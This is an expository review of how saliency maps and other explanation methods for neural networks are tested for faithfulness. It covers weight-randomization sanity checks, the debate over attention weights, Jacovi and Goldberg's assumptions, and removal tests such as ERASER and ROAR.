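*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, by Arushi Gupta and Sanjeev Arora, turns gradient times input into a method that passes by adding one step. They noticed that many pixels in the map for a label have even higher scores in the map for some other label. So they let the labels compete. They compute a map for every label and keep a positive score only if no other label gives that pixel a higher one. They keep a negative score only if no other label gives it a lower one. Every other score becomes zero. In this invented example, the network has labelled an image "3":

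| | Score for "3" | Score for "5" | Score for "7" | Score kept in the map for "3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| Pixel B | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Pixel C | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

With random weights, each label is equally likely to give a pixel its highest or lowest score. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so any one label gives the highest score to about one pixel in 1,000 and the lowest to about as many, which leaves nearly all of its map blank. On VGG-19, the map for a photograph of a bird went almost blank as soon as the output layer was randomized. Comparing labels at each pixel also removed much of the bird from maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation, and the digit from the map of a network trained on shuffled MNIST labels.

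The motive for the competition is sensible, since pixel B is no reason to prefer "3" to "5". But pixel B still adds 0.8 to the score for "3", and the new map assigns it zero. This makes the map less faithful if it should explain the score for "3", but more faithful if it should explain the choice of "3" over the other labels. The randomization test can't show which it should explain, because the number of labels is enough to blank the map once the weights are random. Gupta and Arora judged by eye that the maps of trained networks were about as good as before, and recommend developing subtler and less disruptive tests.

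### The same method on another model

Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that integrated gradients responded to randomized weights more clearly on text than on photographs, but part of this contrast comes from their use of different measures. They used SSIM for the images and cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, for the text. By rank correlation, the text did no better than the photographs. The difference is mainly in the visible structure of the image, which a short list of scored words lacks. A result from photographs is therefore a poor guide to text. They also found that shuffling the training labels changed the explanations for text.

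Even among image models, the verdict depends on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested three detectors, networks that draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. They gave each combination of detector and method a score based on how the maps changed in 15 detections, with higher scores for greater sensitivity to the weights:

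| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Adding SmoothGrad did not change any score. Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that detector has no ReLUs, so the method's special rule for ReLUs never applies and it produces a plain gradient map. On Faster R-CNN, the random network's maps contained a checkerboard pattern, which kept SSIM high even though the pattern had moved across the image. Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend repeating the test for every combination of model and method.

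### Repairing the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) revised the weight randomization test in response to these criticisms. They randomize the layers from the bottom up, or all at once, so that no trained lower layers remain to preserve the pattern. They also endorse a proposal by Binder and colleagues to rescale maps by the typical size of their scores instead of the largest score, which varies arbitrarily from method to method.

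One of two proposed solutions to the problem of noise is Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomization test), which averages each network's maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them. Averaging strongly raised the SSIM of gradient maps and SmoothGrad but barely changed that of guided backpropagation, so noise had made the gradient methods look better than they were. The correction was small, however, and left about nine tenths of the largest gap between methods. That gap shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

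Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel at all. It sorts the scores of a map $e$ into $B$ bins, calculates the share $p_i$ of scores in each bin, and measures how evenly they are spread by their entropy:

$$\xi(e)=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i\log p_i .$$

If $\hat e$ is the map of the fully random network, the result of the test is the relative increase,

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)} .$$

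Suppose 85% of a trained network's scores fall in one of four bins and 5% in each of the others, which gives an entropy of 0.59. If the random network's scores fill the bins equally, its map has an entropy of 1.39, and the result, which is the relative increase in entropy, is 1.36. A positive result means the map became more disorderly, as Hedström and colleagues expect of a faithful method. The invented method that uses the weights as a random seed would no longer pass, because its maps are equally disorderly for both networks.

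An exact method can also get a poor result. If the trained and random weights of a linear model have histograms of the same shape, the test gives its gradient maps a result of zero, even though both maps are correct and every entry may have changed. Binning the scores also discards their positions, so the test can't detect when importance moves from one part of the image to another.

Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods on two ImageNet classifiers and on small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. No method was best on all four. Even when every layer was randomized, no method produced maps as disorderly as random numbers, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all ten underperform. That conclusion assumes that a correct map of a random network should look random. The network with one random filter is a counterexample, because its correct gradient map shows the edges of the image.

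### Recent verdicts

Researchers still use the original test widely, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, includes it among measures of fidelity. Saini and Manikandan (2026), in *FedXCrop*, applied it to a network that diagnoses crop diseases from photographs of leaves. They randomized the network from the output downward and computed rank correlations with the original maps for 40 pictures of apple leaves:

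| Layers randomized | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last block below it | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| All layers | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails, and that much of its map reflects the structure of the image instead of what the classifier learned. The figures of 0.75 and 0.81 are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The maps were made by dropping the signs of the gradients and averaging over 20 noisy copies, and both steps can raise the similarity of accurate maps. The pictures also have plain backgrounds, to which the trained lower layers may hardly respond. When the next four blocks were also randomized, the correlation fell to 0.32, so the map does depend on learned features. It apparently depends much less on how the last layers turn those features into a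 diagnosis.

On the same network, SmoothGrad did better than Grad-CAM when Saini and Manikandan deleted the highest-scoring pixels, and slightly worse when they restored those pixels to a blurred image.

Changing only the similarity measure can reverse the result of a randomization test. The maps (10, 11) and (11, 10) rank their two pixels in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.995. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a real case in an image classifier with a built-in explanation. After full randomization, its maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which suggests a clear failure, but the top tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give.

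*Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the criticisms by Binder and colleagues. It keeps the unsigned rank correlation, although their result about noise also applies to that measure.

Some studies infer too much from a pass. *LAYER* (2025), a study of low back pain, reports that the scores for layers of tissue became much smaller after randomization, and takes this as confirmation that the scores rely on learned weights. Smaller scores do show some dependence on the weights, but if every score shrank by the same factor, the tissue layers would still rank in the same order.

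Later summaries of the verdicts leave out other details. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites Adebayo and colleagues for a table in which integrated gradients and gradient times input pass both the weight and the label test. Adebayo and colleagues had reported mixed results, and the table matches their comparisons of signed attribution values but not their visual comparisons. The survey adds that passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient, and that results depend on the implementation, architecture and dataset.

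*GNN-VIEW* (2026) reports good results for the same two methods on a weather-forecasting model. It uses five random versions of the model and compares the maps with the input as well as with each other. The comparison with the input helps with methods that multiply by the input, since it can show whether two maps are alike only because both resemble the input.

### Why the scores can't rank methods

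Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only as a binary test of whether randomization affects the map. Ranking methods by the score would require knowing how much a correct map should change.

Suppose the correct maps for a trained network and a partly random one have a similarity of 0.4, because the two networks share their lower layers. An exact method scores 0.4. The same method with noise added might score 0.1, and a method that hardly uses the weights might score 0.9. If a lower score counts as better, the noisy method ranks above the exact one. Nobody can know that 0.4 is the correct score without the correct maps.

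Binder and colleagues suggest counting only the pixels the network responds to, or leaving out whatever passes through a skip connection. They concede that such corrections are hard to define and must fit each architecture, so the test would no longer work the same way for every network.

If randomizing a layer changes the class scores but not the map, the map fails the test and can't explain how that layer affected the prediction on those images. Researchers can check for this by recording the class scores along with the maps, as Binder and colleagues did for ResNet-34. Without the scores, an unchanged map may only mean that the network's output hardly changed.

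A clear pass can also be evidence against a specific suspicion, such as that a method only detects edges. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method that searches for a set of pixels sufficient to preserve a network's output. Its maps look rather like the output of an edge detector, so the researchers repeated the search on 100 ImageNet photographs with a fully random network. The new regions overlapped with the original ones by only about 4%, whereas an edge detector would have selected the same regions both times.

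## How faithfulness was separated from plausibility in definitions of interpretability

The tests of saliency maps all assume that an explanation should be true of the network it explains. Two papers that tried to clarify interpretability in 2016 and 2017 gave good reasons to require this but did not do so. Over the next few years, researchers who worked on language models made it a separate requirement.

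### Definitions in 2016 and 2017

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers used "interpretability" to mean several things, often without defining it. He distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what else people can learn from a model after training. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. Most people could do this for a linear model with 20 parameters, but few would claim to do it for one with a thousand. Post-hoc interpretations include saliency maps, written explanations and lists of similar examples.

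People can read a transparent model directly, so there is little risk of a false explanation. Post-hoc interpretations, however, "need not elucidate the exact process by which models work". Lipton compares them to the reasons people give for their own decisions. People may make a decision through one process and explain it through another, but they still count as interpretable in this post-hoc sense.

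Lipton warned that an engineer who adjusts explanations until users like them may end up with "misleading but plausible explanations". His examples are hiring and college admissions, where talk of leadership or originality has often disguised discrimination. He therefore asked anyone who offers a post-hoc interpretation to state its objective and give evidence that the interpretation meets it. The objective can be something other than truth about the model. In one of his examples, a diagnostic model points a doctor to similar cases, which may help the doctor even if this reveals nothing about the model's inner workings.

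Lipton became more cautious about saliency maps between versions of the paper. In 2016 he wrote that they convey which parts of an image the classification depends on most. In a 2017 revision he warned that they may mislead, because moving a single pixel can produce a very different map. He also discussed a system in which one model chooses actions and a second, trained on explanations by human players, generates verbal explanations for them. He noted that these explanations may not faithfully describe the decisions, "however plausible they appear". He thus contrasted faithfulness with plausibility months before Ghorbani and colleagues published their altered images, but he didn't define interpretability in terms of either.

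*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". The definition mentions an audience but not accuracy. In the invented X-ray example, a saliency map highlighting the lungs would satisfy it because the doctor understands the map, even though the network relied on the hospital's marker.

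Doshi-Velez and Kim's reason for wanting interpretability does depend on accurate explanations, though. They want people to check whether a system's reasoning is sound, because nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail or every way a credit score might discriminate. If the explanation is false, people will be checking reasoning that the system never used.

They also proposed ways to evaluate explanations. The most demanding is to let experts do their real work with them, such as doctors making diagnoses. The cheapest involves no people and measures a stand-in for interpretability, such as how few inputs a model uses. This makes sense only if earlier experiments with people have validated the stand-in. Between these extremes are simplified tasks that lay people can do, and an unfaithful explanation could succeed at some of them more easily than at others:

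| Task | What the participant does | Could an unfaithful explanation do well? |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks the better of two explanations | Yes. It only has to look better. |
| Forward simulation | Predicts the model's output from the input and the explanation | Less easily, because the model's own output decides who is right. But the participant may guess it from the input alone. |
| Counterfactual simulation | Names a change to the input that would change the output | Less easily, because the model's response to the change decides who is right. |

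### How selection by ratings favours persuasion

The forced-choice task rewards whatever people prefer. Herman's (2017) position paper, *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguished descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. It warned that if measures of interpretability partly reflect how users think and what they like, researchers who optimize explanations for these measures may build users' biases into the explanations, at the expense of transparency.

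A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an engineer has ten explanation methods and keeps the one that people rate highest. Let $P$ be a method's plausibility and $F$ its faithfulness, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. If the ratings measure only plausibility, the winner's expected faithfulness is

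$$\mathbb{E}[F_{\text{winner}}]=\rho\;\mathbb{E}[\max(P_1,\dots,P_{10})]\approx 1.54\,\rho .$$

The winner's plausibility is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean whatever $\rho$ is. Its faithfulness is on average equal to the mean when $\rho$ is 0, 0.46 standard deviations above it when $\rho$ is 0.3, and 0.46 below it when $\rho$ is −0.3. Ratings can therefore help find faithful methods only if plausible methods also tend to be faithful, and nobody can know that without measuring faithfulness separately.

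A negative correlation is quite possible, for example if the speckle that SmoothGrad removes shows pixels that the network really uses.

Herman stated the concern conditionally and withdrew the paper in October 2019, dissatisfied with its writing and presentation. Jacovi and Goldberg still cite Herman for their definitions of faithfulness and plausibility, and treat "persuasiveness" as another name for plausibility.

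### Workshops where the papers appeared

Papers defining interpretability and papers criticizing saliency maps appeared at some of the same conferences. Lipton presented his paper on June 23, 2016, at a workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference (*Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*, 2016).

The next year, at ICML 2017, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) gave a tutorial, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, based largely on their paper. Kim also co-edited the *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2017), which includes neither that paper nor any critique of saliency maps. The organizers' announcement, ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, calls for interpretable models so that people such as doctors, judges and business executives will adopt and trust predictions.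 A persuasive explanation could also win their trust, whether or not it was accurate.

Herman's paper was part of a symposium at NIPS (now NeurIPS) on December 7, 2017. Kindermans and colleagues presented the constant-shift study at a NIPS workshop that year, and the symposium's proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), do not list it. The organizers of one NIPS workshop, *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* (2017), wrote that explanation methods had yet to prove useful in practice.

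Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argued in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* that similar inputs should receive similar explanations, and found that existing methods did poorly by this standard. The *Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2018) list their paper alongside a benchmark for interpretability methods in deep networks.

Adebayo co-authored the constant-shift study before leading the work on randomization, so there was some overlap in people. Citations are better evidence of influence than shared authors or conference attendance. Jacovi and Goldberg cite Kindermans and colleagues, Ghorbani and colleagues, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, but do not mention the weight randomization test. They also trace the term "faithful interpretability" back to 1985, long before these studies.

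### The dispute over attention weights

For the definitions themselves, Jacovi and Goldberg cite Herman and one side of a 2019 dispute about language models. The models in question were mostly recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and produce a list of numbers $h_i$, called a hidden state, for each word. The hidden state reflects both the word and its context. An attention mechanism gives each word a weight $\alpha_i$, with all weights adding up to 1, and the network makes its prediction from the weighted sum:

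$$c=\sum_i\alpha_i h_i,\qquad \hat y=f(c).$$

Researchers had been displaying the weights as a heat map over the text and reading it as an explanation. Jain and Wallace argued against this on the basis of two experiments. They compared attention weights with importance scores from gradients and found that the two need not correlate strongly. They also searched for very different attention weights that would leave the prediction almost the same. In symbols, with $D$ measuring the difference between two sets of weights and $\epsilon$ a small tolerance,

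$$\max_{\alpha'}\;D(\alpha',\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Big|f\Big(\sum_i\alpha'_ih_i\Big)-f\Big(\sum_i\alpha_ih_i\Big)\Big|\le\epsilon .$$

They often found such weights. The conclusion that attention is not an explanation surprised the field, according to *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023).

A small example shows how such weights can exist. Each hidden state here is a single number. The state for "acting" is as high as the one for "superb" because the network carries information from one word to the next:

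| | "superb" | "acting" | "overall" | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 2 | 2 | 0 | |
| Original attention | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Alternative attention | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

The prediction is the same either way, but one heat map highlights "superb" and the other "acting".

Each experiment depends on a standard of faithfulness. The comparison with gradients depends on the assumption that a valid explanation must agree with other measures of importance. But a gradient describes only how the output responds to small changes, so a disagreement doesn't show which measure is wrong. The search for alternative weights depends on the assumption that a faithful explanation must be exclusive, meaning that no very different explanation fits the same prediction.

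Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, argued that attention need not be the only explanation of a prediction to count as one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. In the example, nothing shows that the trained network could give "acting" a weight of 0.8, so the alternative heat map may explain a model that doesn't exist.

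Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own:

- They replaced the attention weights with equal ones. If a model does just as well without learned attention, the task can't show whether attention explains anything.
- They trained the same model several times from different random starting points, to see how much attention varies anyway.
- They trained whole new models to make similar predictions with different attention.
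- They took attention weights from a trained model, froze them, and used them to guide a simple network that sees each word without its context.

When Wiegreffe and Pinter found models with reliably different attention, the attention weights from those models were poor guides for the simple network. They concluded that the earlier work had not disproved that attention is useful for explanation, but not that attention weights are always faithful. Their poster described performance as "highly task-specific".

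The poster also lists expectations for faithful attention. The model should need it for good performance, models with similar predictions should have similar attention, and the weights should work well in settings without context. The last is a questionable standard of faithfulness. A good guide for the simple network points to words that are informative about the correct label, but the original network may not have used those words. A careful reader's highlights might be a very good guide, yet they would contain no information about the original network.

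Researchers still disagree about whether attention explains a model's predictions. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case, and takes the view that the model's attention over sentences "definitely" provides some useful explanation. The paper tests this by removing the sentences with the highest attention and checking whether the prediction changes.

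*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) is more sceptical. It reports an experiment in which a language model was told to avoid a given word. Where the pull towards the word was strongest, the model's average attention to the word in the instruction was 0.011 when it failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. Its attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The paper treats attention weights as a sign of where information is routed, but warns that they don't directly show how the model uses that information. Both results can be right, since attention may be informative about the decisions of one model but not another.

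### Three assumptions about reasoning

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness by reference to the model's true reasoning process. This leaves open what such a process is, and how anyone could tell whether two models share one. Researchers had answered these questions only implicitly, through the tests they chose. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests:

| Assumption | What it holds | What follows for explanations |
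|---|---|---|
| Model assumption | Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. | A method is unfaithful if it explains two such models differently. An explanation is also unfaithful if it leads to different decisions than the model it explains. |
| Prediction assumption | On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. | A method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. |
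| Linearity assumption | Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. | Under certain circumstances, a heat map can be faithful. |

They describe these as the working definitions of the field and leave the question of whether they are valid for later.

The model assumption can expose a real fault. These two small networks both output the smaller of two inputs:

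$$S_A=x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad S_B=x_2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

Networks A and B both output 1 for the input (2, 1), and both have the gradient map (0, 1) because only the second input affects the result. Guided backpropagation also gives (0, 1) for network B, whose ReLU is off. In network A, the ReLU is on but receives a negative gradient, which guided backpropagation sets to zero. The map for network A becomes (1, 0), which assigns all the importance to the first input even though it doesn't affect the result.

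But the assumption is false if two models can reach the same outputs in different ways. One program might multiply by repeated addition and another by looking up the answer in a table. Their outputs always match, yet an accurate account of one would be a false account of the other. A researcher relying on the model assumption would wrongly count the difference between the two accounts against the method that produced them.

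The prediction assumption has a similar weakness, because nearly identical inputs can need different explanations, as with the network that outputs the larger of two inputs. The linearity assumption fails when parts of the input interact. In "not good", for example, the contribution of "good" depends on the word before it. Jacovi and Goldberg say they do not necessarily endorse the linearity assumption.

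Most of the tests from 2017 to 2019 fit one of the three:

| Test | What a faithful explanation should do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to an image, by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues | Stay similar | Prediction |
| A constant added to every input, by Kindermans and colleagues | Stay the same | Prediction |
| Alternative attention weights for the same text, by Jain and Wallace | Be the only explanation that fits the prediction | Prediction |
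| New models with similar predictions, by Wiegreffe and Pinter | Stay similar | Model |
| Retraining to change the saliency maps, by Heo, Joo and Moon | Stay similar | Model |
| Deleting highly ranked words, by Serrano and Smith | Rank highest the words whose removal changes the decision | Linearity |

Jacovi and Goldberg place the constant shift under the prediction assumption. It fits the model assumption at least as well, because Kindermans and colleagues also adjust the biases. They therefore compare two networks that make the same decisions about the same pictures, with the pictures encoded differently for each network.

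### Where weight randomization fits

The weight randomization test doesn't keep the predictions the same. A network with random weights usually makes different predictions from the trained one, and the researchers expect the map to change as well. The test nevertheless relies on the model assumption, but on a different half of it. The phrase "if and only if" combines two claims:

$$\text{same predictions}\Rightarrow\text{same reasoning},\qquad \text{same reasoning}\Rightarrow\text{same predictions}.$$

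Wiegreffe and Pinter's new models, and the retrained networks of Heo, Joo and Moon, are evidence of unfaithfulness only if models with the same predictions also reason in the same way. The multiplication programs are a counterexample to that claim. Weight randomization requires only that models with the same reasoning make the same predictions, or, put the other way round,

$$\text{different predictions}\Rightarrow\text{different reasoning}.$$

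This is much safer. Two networks that perform the same computation on the same input must produce the same output. So if randomizing a network's weights changes its predictions, it must also change the computation. Likewise, if a network trained on shuffled labels makes different predictions from the original, its computation must be different too.

The test also relies on the assumption that different reasoning leads to different explanations. If two models reason differently, faithful explanations of them should differ somewhere, but not necessarily on every image, as Yona and Greenfeld pointed out for digits on a black background.

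The explanations also have to be detailed enough to show how models differ. Suppose one model scores images by $2x_1$ and another by $-3x_1$, and a positive score means "bird". They disagree about every image whose first pixel is positive. Their gradient maps are (2, 0) and (−3, 0). If an engineer drops the signs and divides each map by its largest value, both become (1, 0). This map is correct for both models, since both use only the first pixel, but it can't explain why one outputs "bird" and the other doesn't.

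Neither half of the model assumption justifies concluding that a saliency map is faithful because it changes, so a method based on random numbers can pass the sanity checks.

### Tests without human judgement

Jacovi and Goldberg also give rules for evaluating faithfulness. Researchers should state whether they are measuring faithfulness or plausibility. They should not use human judgments of an explanation's quality to measure faithfulness, because people who don't already understand the model can only judge whether the explanation sounds right.

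The rule has a partial exception when researchers have built a fault into a network, such as a reliance on a marker. They then know part of the correct explanation and can check a saliency map against it. This is consistent with the rule's purpose because they judge the map by what they know about the network, not by whether it convinces them.

Correct answers supplied by people are unsuitable for testing faithfulness for the same reason. A faithful explanation of a mistake should show how the model went wrong. A test that rewards maps for highlighting what a person would have used penalizes that explanation.

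Researchers also should not infer faithfulness from how well people perform with an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the answers with better-looking highlights and so make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. The case is extreme, but any correlation between how plausible the explanations are and how accurate the model is would help users in the same way.

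The rules apply to every kind of model. Rudin has argued that models designed to be interpretable give more faithful explanations than post-hoc methods, but Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to test that claim for each model. They cite attention as a mechanism that people trusted too easily.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Researchers had mostly used the three assumptions to show that some method was not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive because they expect every method to fail eventually, and they call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". An explanation is an approximation that leaves information out, so it will deviate from the model's reasoning for some inputs.

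They argue from the pigeonhole principle that if there are more possible reasoning processes than possible explanations, some different processes must share an explanation. This shows that explanations are incomplete, but not that they are wrong, because "the network relied on the marker" can be true of two networks that process the marker differently. Stronger evidence for their view is that researchers had found failures in one method after another.

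They therefore propose to measure degrees of faithfulness. A method might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions. Or it might be reliable for some inputs and not for others, in which case a doctor could use it for the scans where it is reliable. They leave formally defining these degrees to future work.

They want to be able to say when a method is "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice". How much faithfulness is enough depends on what someone wants to do with the explanation, so the choice of threshold involves human needs, even though the rule against human judgement still applies to measuring faithfulness.

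### Explanations as something people use

A complete list of a network's weights and calculations would be perfectly faithful, but no doctor could use it. Many researchers therefore include comprehension in their definition of interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that the right explanation depends on the user's time and expertise. A doctor at the bedside needs an explanation that is quick to understand, while a scientist may spend hours on the details. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) also treats human needs as central to both design and evaluation.

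Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) had already combined the two concerns in *Interpretable machine learning*. Besides accurate predictions, they ask for descriptive accuracy, which Jacovi and Goldberg list as another name for faithfulness, and for relevance, judged relative to a human audience. In this framework, an explanation can fail because it is wrong about the model or because it is of no use to the people who need it.

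In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found that faithfulness alone was not enough either. They examined models in which a selector picks some words from a text and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably received no other input.

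But the selector could determine the answer itself and encode it in its choice of words. For example, it might select words near the beginning of a text for one answer and near the end for another. A user would think the meaning of the words had determined the answer, when their position had.

Jacovi and Goldberg tested the highlights for such a signal by training another classifier to predict the model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. For news stories in four categories, it was right 35% to 42% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% for guessing. For film reviews, it was right up to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On one dataset of medical evidence, one model's highlights gave no advantage over guessing. The positions therefore often carried information about the decision, but this doesn't prove that the predictor used it. The relevant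 words might also naturally appear in different positions in different categories.

Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that an explanation must be true in the way people will understand it, a requirement they call aligned faithfulness. To meet it, they proposed a model that first makes a prediction, then selects words as evidence for it, and finally verifies that those words support the same prediction. An explanation gets no credit under this requirement for being convincing, but an engineer still has to know how people will read a highlight to check whether that reading is correct.

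In the same paper, they wrote that researchers in language processing had settled on faithfulness as the key property of an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition had required only that people could understand an explanation, whereas the newer work requires an explanation to be accurate about the model, however easy it is to understand. Sun (2026) takes this position in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Sun regards faithfulness, plausibility and utility (whether an explanation helps people reach their goals) as complementary, but considers plausibility and utility insufficient because a readable, persuasive explanation can still misrepresent how the model decided.

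The competing position holds that interpretability is a construction that serves human purposes rather than revealing an independent reality. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) attributes this position to Lipton, who wrote that interpretations serve objectives people consider important but struggle to express formally. Lipton's warning about misleading explanations is hard to reconcile with a strong version of this position, since an explanation can mislead someone about a model only if there are facts about the model that it can get wrong.

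## Measuring faithfulness by removing parts of the input

Randomization can show that a method ignores the network, but not that an explanation is right. In removal tests, researchers try to check this by deleting the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the model's output changes. If the model relied on those inputs, it should do worse without them.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

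DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two measures for language models. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the words that support the correct answer. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that a model gives its predicted class for the text $x$, let $R$ be the words an explanation highlights, and let $x\setminus R$ be the text without them. Then

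$$\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x\setminus R),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(R).$$

For example, a model might give a film review a 0.90 probability of being favourable. The probability falls to 0.30 without the top-ranked words and is 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.60, a high value, which means that the prediction depended on those words. Sufficiency is 0.05, and confusingly a low value is good here, because it means that the words were nearly enough by themselves. A negative comprehensiveness would mean that the model became more confident after losing the words that supposedly supported its prediction.

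An explanation could do well on both measures by highlighting the whole text. DeYoung and colleagues therefore fix the number of words, for example at the average number that people marked in that dataset. They also average the results over several cuts, from the top 1% of words to the top half, and compare them with those for random word scores. These are their averages for a model that classifies film reviews:

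| Source of the word scores | Agreement with the words people marked | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Of the three real methods, attention agreed best with people but had the lowest comprehensiveness, while LIME agreed least and had the highest. The most plausible highlights were therefore not the most faithful here, but on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, LIME came first in both agreement and comprehensiveness.

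LIME's good results warrant some caution because the test closely resembles the way LIME scores words. LIME gets these scores by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the text.

### Missing information or damage

A drop in a network's score after parts of the input are deleted doesn't prove that those parts mattered. A review with half its words deleted, or a photograph with half its pixels blanked, is unlike anything in the network's training data. The network may fail on such out-of-distribution inputs simply because they are unfamiliar.

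Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was therefore still present, and most of the original drop occurred because the first network had not been trained on altered photographs.

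One response is to choose a less damaging replacement for the removed parts. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tested several replacements on models that read scanned documents. They replaced random parts of the documents and kept the replacement that hurt performance least, reasoning that the extra loss from the others probably came from how strange the altered documents were. This is sensible, but a replacement can also do little harm because it leaves information behind, as a blurred patch would.

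Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, found a similar problem with adding noise to a language model's internal representation of words. When the model had to tell illogical statements from logical ones, the noise made it give both answers about the same probability. Swapping in words that changed the correct answer made the model switch answers. But a swap tests the difference between two particular texts, not the effect of removing a word.

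### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues' own answer is to let the network get used to the holes. Their procedure, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Make a saliency map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour. Do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each altered training set and measure its accuracy on the matching test set.
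4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

A good map should make accuracy fall quickly. As controls, they also removed pixels at random and by the output of a Sobel edge detector, neither of which uses the network. Besides ImageNet, they used Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs, and Food 101, a set of pictures of dishes. With 90% of the pixels gone, the retrained networks had these accuracies, in per cent:

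| How the removed pixels were chosen | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| At random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient map | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
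| VarGrad | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

Hooker and colleagues report that the three basic maps did worse than random choice at every fraction removed, but in their own figures guided backpropagation did slightly better than random choice on all three datasets when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help either. On Birdsnap, accuracy was still 65.02% after removing 90% of the pixels, chosen using a smoothed gradient map, which is hardly below the accuracy for unmodified photographs.

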